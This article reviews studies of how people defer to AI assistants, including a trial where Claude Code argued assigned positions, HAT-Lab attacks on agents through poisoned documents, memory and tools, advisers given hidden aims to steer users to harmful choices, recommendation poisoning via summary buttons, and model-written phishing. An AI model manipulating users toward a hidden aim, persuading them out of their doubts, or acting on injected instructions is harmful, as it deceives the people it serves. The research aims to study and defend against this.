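The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to establish what caused what. Each acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. Farms had chosen whether to sign up, which made the analysis hard because those that joined might already have been better run. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it, and had decided that the service needed to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%.

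Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and handed in an estimate, a margin of uncertainty and a recommendation. On the way they faced four analytical decisions, which Turner lists along with the final one:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison method | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
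| Farms assessed | Full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

A levels adjustment compares the productivity of farms with and without the service, after allowing for other differences between them. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's productivity changed over time. An analyst can weight farms by production to show the board what happens to the cooperative's total output, or weight them equally to show what happens to a typical member. A competent analyst could defend either option in every row.

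### How much the agent's lean mattered

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time and the other option 14%, a flip rate of 72 percentage points (86 − 14). If nobody went against the agent just to be contrary, the coin toss determined 72% of these decisions, and in the other 28% the analyst would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured. An effect this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p < 0.001).

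The agent's lean had a much weaker effect on the recommendation itself. It moved the share of participants recommending a given policy by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the lean made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up about 7% of the time, so the result misses the conventional 5% threshold. Each participant made only one recommendation, and with about 25 people under each lean, 17 points is roughly four people.

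Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the lean could get people to recommend a policy that went against their own estimate, such as extending a service whose measured benefit fell short of the board's threshold. The effect was 23 points (p = 0.110), again too uncertain to draw a conclusion from.

The recommendations did depend on the agent. The four earlier coin flips alone could have predicted 82% of them, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The likely reason is that the choice of measure can determine whether the service clears the board's threshold. For example, the service might raise yield per hectare by 5% but yield relative to costs by only 2%, because the advisers tell farms to buy more fertiliser. Once the measure is chosen, the recommendation follows without any further push from the agent. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating,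 but it suggests that a reviewer who looks only at the last step will miss most of the influence.

### People who had already taken a side

According to KIberblick, on 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. Herdagdelen and colleagues suspect that many participants had no opinion yet. On 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

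Some of the 86% may therefore reflect people accepting a reasonable default on a question they had not considered. Cases in which the participant already had a view are more informative. When the agent disagreed with that view, 60% switched, 53 points more than when it agreed, which implies that only about 7% switched without opposition. The coin decided whether the agent would agree or disagree, so stubborn and pliable people should be equally common in both groups. The sample is small, however, because participants spoke first on at most 23% of about 200 decisions, or fewer than 50.

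### How participants explained their choices

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody guessed that the agent had an assigned position. People who had gone along with the agent every time it favoured an option were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

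The 15% supports only limited conclusions. When asked to justify a choice, a person whom a colleague has convinced will normally give the reason without mentioning the colleague. The agent may have convinced the participants in the same way. The paper does not establish whether it persuaded them or they simply went along.

Either way, a manager who read these justifications could not have told which choices came from the agent. Turner, a data scientist, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. People can also misjudge how AI affects their speed. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Becker and colleagues in which software developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 20% slower.

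### How much harm did the deference do?

Following the agent was not an error in this trial, because both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly. It is also normal to follow a knowledgeable colleague's advice. The trial varied which option the agent favoured but did not include a human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether a persuasive colleague would have had less effect.

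The agent also seems to have made the work better. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the figures on leans, because the analyses without the agent came from a separate, small group. All 50 participants in the trial had the agent, and the coin flips decided only what it favoured. Differences between the people in the two groups could explain part of the 49-point gap in serious flaws, though probably not all of it.

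If the figures are right, professionals make far fewer mistakes with the agent, but it settles most of the choices that have no right answer. Many employers would accept that trade. However, a careful reviewer can see the mistakes but not the choices the agent has settled. KIberblick points out that a review that looks only for errors will pass an analysis that leans one way but contains no errors. A signature on a recommendation also becomes weaker evidence that somebody reached an independent judgement.

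The trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues has some weaknesses. Publicly registering an analysis plan stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result, but they registered theirs after the first 17 participants had started. This hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, though it would matter more for a borderline result such as the 17 points on the recommendation. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. An agronomist with firm opinions about yield per hectare might have been harder to sway.

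The agent had instructions to take a side. Ordinary agents don't, but they aren't neutral either. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent with no assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If dozens of firms give the same kind of question to the same model, they may all get the same answer and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, much as investors in NEI Webworld did with messages posted under many names.

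Analysts who work without an agent can also let their own beliefs affect their results, though. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) returns to a project in which many teams of social scientists used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Borjas and Breznau had found that the researchers' own beliefs were a major reason why the teams' results differed. Those beliefs affected the results through defensible choices, such as which waves of a survey to include. In the 2026 study, two AI coding agents were given an anti-immigration belief in their instructions, and their average estimates barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

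An agent's default may thus be less partisan than the preference of the analyst it replaces. (An instruction to argue for an option evidently differs from a stated belief, since the Greenfields agent did as it was told.) But the agent also removes variety. Human analysts lean in different directions, so anyone who compares several teams can see that the answer depends on who did the work. If every team adopts the same agent's lean, comparing them no longer reveals this.

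### When the advice is wrong

Medical trials can measure overreliance directly because a diagnosis can be right or wrong. In a study that *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases and recommendations from a systematically biased AI, which made their diagnoses less accurate. Some clinicians also received visual explanations of the AI's output. Such explanations should help doctors notice a model's errors, but they did not eliminate the loss of accuracy. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown, even though a fair number of the explanations contained errors.

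Training people to use AI does not necessarily prevent automation bias. In a randomised trial published in the journal NEJM AI in 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues found this bias among AI-trained physicians who received erroneous advice from a language model.

However, doctors also sometimes distrust correct outputs. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measured both this aversion and overreliance. With a model that reasoned but could not use tools, the overreliance rate was 27.4% and the aversion rate was 52.9%, although the second figure represents only 37 cases. Both rates were lower with an agentic model, which used tools and showed the steps it had taken.

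The physicians in that study evidently read the reasoning. In 50 cases they rejected the agentic model's reasoning as circular or invented, and in 49 of those they also did not rank its final answer first. This is good practice, but it protects patients only if the displayed reasoning is related to how the model reached its answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which the two were unrelated.

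Radiologists are the clearest case of too little deference. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Access to its predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they often overrode the high-confidence ones.

Radiologists resisted a tool that is usually better than they are, while the Greenfields analysts gave way on a coin flip. Nobody has run the two experiments side by side, but the situations differ in ways that probably matter. A radiologist forms an impression within moments of looking at the scan, and so already has an opinion to weigh against the prediction. Most of the analysts had not taken a position when the agent offered one. The agent also supplied an argument they could paste into the report, and wrote the code that carried out the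 choice. A prediction alone gives a doctor no argument to repeat and saves no work. If these differences explain the results, deference will grow as assistants do more of the work and explain themselves more fluently.

### Asking the assistant whether it is sure

Workers who doubt an assistant's output will often raise those doubts with the assistant. Randazzo and colleagues studied consultants who tried to check a language model's output this way, and found that the model responded with more persuasion, which they call "persuasion bombing".

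The same thing could easily happen to the payments clerk. The co-pilot reports that a supplier's new bank account is genuine, and the clerk asks whether it is certain. The co-pilot lists four reasons: the thread goes back to March, the signature matches, the invoice number follows the last one, and the amount is typical. All four come from the fraudster's email and its attachment, so the reply only repeats the original evidence at greater length, yet the clerk now feels that the matter has been checked again. A more conscientious clerk who asks three times would get even more reasons to pay, all drawn from the same evidence.

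An assistant that is right should defend its answer when questioned and give its reasons. One that gave way at the first sign of doubt would be no use as a check on the clerk's own mistakes. But if the assistant defends wrong answers just as convincingly as right ones, the clerk learns nothing from asking. To find out whether questioning an assistant helps, researchers would have to challenge it on both kinds of answer and measure people's discernment, here meaning whether they can tell the replies apart.

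Other people never doubt the assistant's answer. Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Automation bias is similar, but it also covers people who abandon a correct judgement of their own, whereas people who surrender may never form one. Both patterns seem to occur in the Greenfields trial. The analysts who gave up a stated view had at least engaged in an argument. The 39% of decisions in which the participant took no position and asked for no alternatives look more like surrender, although some of those participants may have thought hard without typing anything.

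The distinction affects what a firm should do. A clerk who has lost an argument with the assistant needs evidence from another source, such as a phone call to the supplier, while one who never considered the question needs a reason to do so. Most of the remedies that Herdagdelen and colleagues propose, such as having the agent argue both sides or first ask what the user thinks, address the second problem.

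In a position paper that draws on other people's experiments, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build agents makes surrender more likely. Users have to pursue a goal while supervising an agent whose plans, tool calls and intermediate results arrive faster than anyone can follow. The agent also keeps asking for permission, and users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. They fall back on shortcuts, such as treating citations or a fluent style as signs of accuracy. Users also prefer and trust models that flatter them, so their satisfaction doesn't show whether they are still supervising.

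### Finishing more and understanding less

Ma and colleagues observed this deference in a study of 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, who said aloud what they were thinking as they worked. All of them used the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a task that a large US software company had previously given to applicants for data science jobs. The participants had 30 minutes, whereas the applicants had been given several days but no AI.

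The task was to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the data did not record who had left. The instructions made this clear, and participants had to construct a substitute and think about what it could legitimately show.

When Ma and colleagues simply gave the agent the instructions, it made an error that statisticians call label leakage. It might, for example, label everyone who works long hours and rarely meets their manager as "likely to leave", then train a model to predict that label from working hours and meetings with managers. The model reaches an accuracy of about 0.90 or more by rediscovering the rule that produced the label, and this high score makes it easy to miss that the model has learned nothing about who leaves.

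Participants submitted 20 notebooks, of which 15 presented a trained model, and 11 of those 15 contained data leakage. Participants who delegated more completed more of the task, but they understood the work less well and were more likely to produce an invalid solution than those who stayed more involved.

Some of this trade-off is built into the task. A person who spends the half hour thinking and never trains a model cannot introduce label leakage, so finishing more creates more chances to make mistakes. Ma and colleagues also did not assign anyone to delegate, and people who delegate a lot may differ in other ways from people who don't. The study had 20 participants and a tight time limit, and they describe their findings as a source of hypotheses. The trap is still instructive, because more than half the participants submitted a notebook that mishandled the missing data even though the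 instructions had warned about it.

Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident, engaged and satisfied, and found the task less taxing, but raters did not score their notebooks any higher. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they delegated. An employer who surveyed staff about their use of AI would therefore learn little about the quality of their work.

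### Does expertise protect?

Expertise in data science seemed to help the 20 professionals. Those with more expertise more often broke the problem into parts, questioned assumptions and reviewed the agent's output critically. Novices more often copied and pasted, handed over substantive decisions and checked the results only superficially.

凤凰网 reports that in the Greenfields trial, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and lower trust in AI did not consistently reduce the influence of the agent's lean. Fifty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from these factors, but a large one should have shown up, given how strong the overall effect was.

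The results are compatible if expertise mainly helps people recognise mistakes. A data scientist who has met label leakage before knows where to look when an accuracy score is suspiciously high. An analyst who sees a sound argument for difference-in-differences has no mistake to find, and knowing the method well may even make the argument easier to accept. Likewise, experience might help the clerk spot a forged invoice but would give no warning about an honest preference for paying next week. False statements are harder to catch when they come from an assistant that someone has turned against its user, since they may look exactly like sound ones.

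Professionals also aren't experts in everything their job titles cover. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts over-rely on AI especially when they work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Even in familiar work, experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. Agents also encourage people to work outside their field. Ma and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 16.8% of ChatGPT use at work involved tasks from outside the person's own occupation. Any protection that expertise gives is likely to be weakest on these tasks.

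It also takes time to use. The experts in the think-aloud study often left the task unfinished to examine what the agent had done. A manager who judged the notebooks only by how complete they were at the end of the half hour would have ranked many of the careful workers below people who had left the decisions to the agent and submitted a model that predicted nothing.

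## What happens when the assistant is steered against its user?

The agent in the Greenfields trial argued honestly, and most of the analysts whom Herdagdelen and colleagues studied followed it. Someone who secretly turns an assistant against its user benefits from the same deference. Experiments on such assistants are recent, and most participants noticed nothing wrong.

A clerk who receives an unexpected email about new bank details has an obvious reason to wonder whether it is genuine, but reads a co-pilot's summary of that email differently, having asked for it. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?". People who delegate a task behave like managers, checking that the result is complete and looks competent. Phishing training mostly teaches them to distrust strangers, which is little help when the problem is in work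 they requested. The summary may also remove clues, because a co-pilot that rewrites a fraudulent email in clean prose drops the odd phrasing that might have given it away.

Li and colleagues call deception through a compromised assistant "agent-mediated deception".

### Nine tasks, each with an attack

To measure how often people notice, Li and colleagues built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory). They recruited 329 people online and kept 303 after excluding those who rushed, ignored the instructions or gave meaningless answers. The participants were well educated and used to AI. About 89% had at least a bachelor's degree, 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and 51% used language models every day.

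Each person completed three of nine tasks with an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a session of about 40 minutes. Every task contained an attack and came with realistic materials, such as a working email program and a full set of code files.

| What the attack corrupted | Tasks | Harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Material the agent read | Writing cover letters; choosing a job candidate; writing a medical report; assessing code; searching the web | A poor letter; a skewed ranking; a wrong diagnosis; a flawed assessment; unreliable citations |
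| The agent's memory | Suggesting a software library; booking appointments and travel; answering email | A malicious package; leaks of private information |
| The agent's tools | Comparing transport options | A false price that favours one company |

In preliminary tests, the attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time on GPT-4o and at least 93% of the time on five other models. Nearly everyone therefore had the same experience, but these rates are weak evidence of how easily attackers can compromise current assistants, because all six models date from 2025 or earlier.

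Participants saw one of three kinds of warning. The first was a static disclaimer shown once, at the start. The second was a small icon with a reminder beside each of the agent's replies. The third was an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output, and stayed until the participant acknowledged it.

A questionnaire then asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, but counted participants as having identified the attack only if they also described it correctly.

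| Warning | Noticed something wrong | Task attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | 8.6% | 47 of 549 |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% | 36 of 180 |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 45 of 180 |

The arithmetic works only if these percentages are shares of task attempts, three per person, although Li and colleagues present them as shares of users. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed at least one of the three attacks they met. That is better than 8.6%, but nearly three-quarters still missed all three.

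Correct identification rose from 2.7% of attempts (15 of 549) with the disclaimer to 17.2% (31 of 180) with the alert. About a third of those who noticed something with the disclaimer could explain what it was, compared with more than two-thirds with the alert. This is the best evidence that the alert did more than make people uneasy, although an alert that appears next to the suspicious output also supplies part of the answer. Only 24% of the people who got the disclaimer confirmed having seen it, so it had little opportunity to help.

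The paper describes randomly assigning people to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but its results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60, and it does not explain the difference. Both sets add up to 303. If many of the 183 took part separately, for example before the other warnings were ready, they may have differed from the rest in ways that random assignment would have ruled out. The gap between the disclaimer and the other two warnings is probably too large for such differences to explain fully. The reminder and the alert differed by only nine attempts, which could easily be chance, so the study does not show that a warning has to interrupt people to work.

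### Why the alert worked better on some tasks

The alert's effect varied widely from task to task.

| Task | Noticed with static disclaimer | Noticed with interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Travel booking | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. Anyone can reread a letter or open a cited web page in a few seconds. To find a false price in a travel comparison, a person has to look up the competitor's real price, and someone who has just clicked through an alert may not bother.

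The explanation is plausible, but each percentage for the alert is based on only about 20 people, so 50% is ten people and 15% is three, and nobody measured how long the checks took. Another possible explanation is that some attacks were easier to see than others. A user can see a strange passage in a letter, but a leak of private information by email may leave nothing to see.

Even so, the idea has a practical use in the payments office. If an alert only tells the clerk to be careful about a new bank account, the clerk has to do all the work of checking it. Checking is easier if the alert also displays the supplier's phone number from the firm's own files.

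### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Every task in HAT-Lab contained an attack, so nobody could raise a false alarm, and the experiment can't show whether the alert improved discernment. Suppose that people with the disclaimer would have reported something odd in 2% of clean tasks, and people with the alert in 9%. The d′ measure of discernment would then be about 0.7 for both groups, and the whole improvement from 8.6% to 25.0% would reflect a greater readiness to say that something looked wrong. These false-alarm rates are invented, but the experiment can't rule them out. The rise in correct identification suggests that at least some of the improvement was real. A future trial could settle this by mixing clean and corrupted tasks.

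Conditions for alerts were also easier in HAT-Lab than in real work, since none could appear in a task that was free of attacks. Suppose a firm's co-pilot processes 10,000 documents a month, of which attackers have tampered with 10. A detector that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will produce 9 genuine alerts and about 200 false ones. Only about one alert in 23 will be genuine, so the clerks will probably start to dismiss them. Clerks who are used to alerts may also assume that the tenth tampered document is safe because the detector did not flag it.

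### Six ways to miss an attack

Li and colleagues draw on what participants wrote to identify six patterns of thinking that led people to miss attacks. The most basic is task-focused tunnelling, in which people concentrate so hard on finishing that they don't attend to risks. Partial verification means checking the first few results and trusting the rest. For example, a clerk might compare three account numbers with the firm's records and then approve another twenty without checking them. In what the paper calls utility override, people see a risk but accept it because the agent saves so much work. Algorithmic adherence is the assumption that an agent which performs well must also be secure. Vigilance degradation means gradually becoming less careful after a run of good experiences. Finally, some people show a transparency preference, taking warnings as a sign that a system is trustworthy.

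According to Li and colleagues, these patterns reinforce one another. Someone discovers how useful the agent is, checks less, sees nothing go wrong, and eventually hands over judgement altogether. This resembles the surrender that Shaw and Nave describe, and it may well happen over months in an office. But the evidence consists of quotations from people who each took part in one short session, and Li and colleagues do not report how many people showed each pattern.

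They also argue that people know which tasks are dangerous but don't act any more carefully. Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. In the published example of the questionnaire, participants learn about the manipulation before they rate how severe such a problem would be, which weakens this argument. People who learn that an attacker has altered a medical report will naturally call that serious, even if they didn't have the danger in mind while they worked.

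### Experts and sceptics

IT and technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than other participants under every warning: 6.8% versus 9.6% with the disclaimer, 18.4% versus 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% versus 26.5% with the alert. With the disclaimer, none of them noticed the malicious software package, while 8.1% of the others did. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output and, finding it good, stop asking how the agent arrived at it.

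That may be right, but the figures barely support it. Across all three warnings, the professionals noticed something in 44 of 357 attempts (12.3%) and everyone else in 84 of 552 (15.2%). If expertise made no difference, a gap this large would still arise about one time in five. Li and colleagues report no statistical test. They also directed people with relevant backgrounds towards the coding and medical tasks, so the professionals may have faced attacks that were harder to spot. It is safer to conclude only that technical expertise did not visibly help. The difference by education is clearer. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, while people with less education noticed 10.7% (p = 0.003).

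Scepticism did seem to help. The 85 people who noticed at least one attack had started with slightly less trust in AI than the others (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale), and 81% of them had previously had a bad experience with it, against 65% of the others. In the 37% of attempts where participants said they relied on their own judgement to assess the output, they noticed something 19.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% overall. Li and colleagues describe this as a 39.5% higher rate, which is a difference of 5.5 percentage points. But the overall rate includes those same attempts. In the remaining attempts the rate was about 11%, so relying on one's own judgement was associated with a rate about 9 points higher.

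People who reported low trust in the agent's output noticed something strange in 23.2% of tasks, against 7.0% for those who reported more trust. This is weak evidence that scepticism helps people spot an attack, because they rated their trust after the task, and spotting the attack may have lowered it.

### Warnings that reassure

Most worryingly, many participants who saw reminders or alerts but still missed the attacks reported that their trust in AI systems had gone up. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". The warnings seem to have made these participants feel safer without helping them notice the attacks.

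Participants also rated how pleasant the experience had been. In the alert group, people who had missed the attacks gave an average of 4.59 out of 5, and people who had noticed one gave 3.96. Li and colleagues take the group's high ratings as a sign that users welcome useful friction, but the ratings were higher among the people the alert had failed to protect. A firm that chose its warnings by staff satisfaction would therefore risk choosing ones that reassure staff without protecting them.

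Li and colleagues suggest using HAT-Lab like a flight simulator, in which employees experience an attack safely and learn from it. With the reminder or the alert, over 90% of the people who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. Nobody has yet tested whether they became more cautious, or whether they also became more suspicious of sound work.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

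HAT-Lab's attacks mostly altered work that the user had requested. A steered assistant can also mislead through its advice, and Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this. Their study appeared as a preprint, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), and the journal PNAS published the final version in September 2026.

The 233 participants each considered three everyday decisions. Some were financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others emotional, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One of the harmful fitness trackers probably did not exist, another exceeded the buyer's budget, and the third looked cheap but required a subscription. Participants rated all four options out of 10 before and after talking to an AI adviser for at least ten turns.

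One of the three advisers was neutral. The second secretly aimed to promote a particular harmful option. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points if the person ended up with that option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics to choose from. All three ran on GPT-4o and had a profile of the participant's personality.

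The steered advisers multiplied participants' odds of rating the promoted option above the best one by 5.2 to 8.0. If 20% of people would have preferred the worse option anyway, multiplying the odds by 5 would raise that to 56%. Nonalgorithmic reports shifts of up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 points in the emotional ones. Adding the tactics did not reliably make the adviser more effective.

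Most people still found the advice helpful. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% called the two steered advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% called one of the steered advisers helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one. A few participants volunteered that they suspected an ulterior motive.

Participants made hypothetical choices among unbranded products for an imaginary person with fixed needs. People may resist steering more when their own money and plans are at stake, and a clerk with ten years' experience of suppliers knows far more about them than a participant could know about an invented fitness tracker. Participants' ratings may also differ from what they would actually do.

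### Real money and a declared interest

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, addressed some of these problems with an experiment in which choices had financial consequences. Participants put a fixed amount into an index fund at regular intervals and had to choose between two providers. One charged a small commission on each contribution and took 9% of the final sum. The other charged three times the commission but took only 3% at the end. An investor finally receives

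R = (x − β)(1 − α) × G

where x is each contribution, β the commission, α the share taken at the end, and G the total growth of the index. Both funds track the same index, so G is the same for both, and whichever provider has the higher value of (x − β)(1 − α) is better however the market performs. If the smaller commission were £1, a person who contributed £20 each time would have £17.29 to multiply by G with the first provider and £16.49 with the second. With contributions of £50, the second would be better, at £45.59 against £44.59. There is a right answer, but finding it takes some arithmetic.

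A coin flip decided which provider a chatbot would promote. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) gives the results for about 3,700 participants:

| Source of advice | Chose the better provider |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Chatbot promoting the better provider | 87% |
| Chatbot promoting the worse provider | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot promoting the worse provider, with the bank's interest disclosed | 35% |
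| Human on commission promoting the worse provider | 49% |

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which picked the better provider in 99% of 1,000 test runs when asked a neutral question. So the same model could have prevented most of the mistakes it caused.

Disclosing the conflict of interest made no measurable difference. Investors in the bank version knew that another participant, who played the bank, would earn money depending on their choice, but they followed the bad advice just as often. Greubel and colleagues cite a similar finding by Salvi and colleagues that labelling products as sponsored did not significantly weaken a chatbot's influence. This is probably because people who know about the conflict have a reason to be careful but still have to do the arithmetic themselves. People doing the travel task in HAT-Lab had the same difficulty, because they could see an alert but had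 no quick way to find the true price.

The human advisers had less influence than the chatbot, even though they earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they were promoting. People who worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's influence but didn't match it. Greubel and colleagues tentatively attribute the remaining difference to more persuasive argument, because the chatbot's side of the conversation scored 6.2 out of 9 for persuasiveness and the humans' side scored 4.7. But GPT-5 mini both gave the advice and scored the conversations, and it may rate its own style more highly.

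People do not always follow a chatbot they find persuasive. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a real donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the groups. This may be because people already know what they think about giving money away, whereas few have a view on fund fees.

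Values do not guarantee protection, however. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes research from the journal *Science Advances* on writing tools that suggest the next few words. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that biased suggestions moved the opinions of more than 2,500 participants on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. The participants were unaware of the influence, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented it. Unlike a donor talking to a chatbot, they were writing the argument themselves, with the tool's words in it, as office workers do every day when they draft reports with an assistant.

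### A hidden aim matters more than tactics

The largest of these experiments, by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy question, an investment or which nutritional supplement to choose. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that was told to use manipulative tactics in support of a hidden aim. Others talked to a version that had a hidden aim but was told not to deceive or invent facts. The rest used no AI and read a set of cards that were also one-sided, so the results show how much more influence a conversation had than biased written material.

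The model had a strong effect on investment decisions, including whether participants staked a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen. It had less effect on views about policy and least on health choices. Reading the cards was more likely to strengthen people's existing preference for a supplement than talking to the version of the model without manipulative instructions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training made it repetitive on health topics. The health cards, which quoted supposed members of focus groups, may also have been unusually persuasive. Either way, an assistant that proves harmless in one kind of work could still be harmful in another.

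In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use such tactics, and 8.8% when it did not. Yet the two versions often changed people's minds and behaviour about equally. Participants tended to change less in the intended direction when the conversation included appeals to fear or guilt, so those tactics may have backfired. They tended to change more when it disparaged other people or sowed doubt about their surroundings. These are correlations from many comparisons, with no correction for chance findings, so they are only suggestive.

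Sabour, Liu and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from adding tactics, using a different model and different decisions. Together, the two results count against relying on scans of an assistant's output for threats, guilt trips and false urgency. A scan would catch a crude attack but could easily miss a calm, reasonable case for the wrong option. It looks more promising to check for the hidden aim by putting the same question to a clean copy of the model and comparing the answers. In the fund experiment, this would have exposed nearly every bad recommendation. The check would fail if the vendor had built the bias into the model, because the clean copy would share it.

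The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 14. On health and policy, Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action even though their beliefs had strengthened less. A multinational firm that tests its co-pilot on staff in London therefore cannot assume the results apply in Bangalore.

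### Companies that already do this

Covert steering also happens outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Besides requesting a summary, clicking such a button sends the user's assistant an instruction to remember something in later conversations, for example that the company is a trusted source or should be recommended first. Microsoft's security researchers, who call this practice AI Recommendation Poisoning, found more than 50 different instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries and noted that the tools for making them were freely available.

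The companies appear to want publicity rather than stolen money, but the effect on a worker could resemble that of the steered advisers. Suppose the payments clerk clicks one of these buttons in March while reading an article about invoicing software. In June, the firm wants a new payment service and the clerk asks the co-pilot to compare five of them. The co-pilot favours the company whose button the clerk clicked, and the clerk couldn't find the cause by rereading the comparison. Schneier on Security's *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026) quotes Microsoft's warning that the same method could bias advice about health, finance and security.

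Microsoft's figures show that ordinary businesses, not only criminals, have a motive to bias other people's assistants and are acting on it. The figures count only attempts, so they do not show how often an assistant stored the instruction, how much its recommendations changed or whether anyone lost money as a result.

Vendors that sell advertising may have a similar motive. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models handle conflicts between what is best for the user and what earns the company money. According to Greubel and colleagues, such evaluations show that commercial incentives can lead models to recommend more expensive sponsored products or to obscure the conflict.

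The Decoder reports that Microsoft advises users to check where a link leads before clicking and to regularly review and delete an assistant's saved memories. Reading the memories takes a minute or two, and people in HAT-Lab seemed most willing to carry out quick checks like this. But a clerk has to think of checking, and has no reason to when the assistant gives a helpful comparison of payment services. If the IT department inspected the memories of every co-pilot in the firm, the check would not depend on any one clerk becoming suspicious.

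## Can an assistant protect workers from phishing, scams and other outside deception?

An assistant that nobody has tampered with can check every message a worker receives, even when the worker is tired or busy. The best trial so far suggests that this helps people tell fraudulent messages from genuine ones, mainly because they raise fewer false alarms. But the assistant's help also makes them more likely to miss any fraud that it misses. The usual alternative, training people to spot fraud by themselves, achieves little, and language models have made convincing fraud much cheaper to produce.

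### Personalised phishing for three cents

Phishing is sending fraudulent messages to get people to click a link, hand over a password or make a payment. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient, which used to take criminals time. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) used a field experiment with about 7,700 people at a university to test whether language models could do this work. The researchers' software searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what it found and wrote an email based on the summary.

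| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, from a human-written template | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 3.7% |
| Personalised by models | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human expert | 24.2% |

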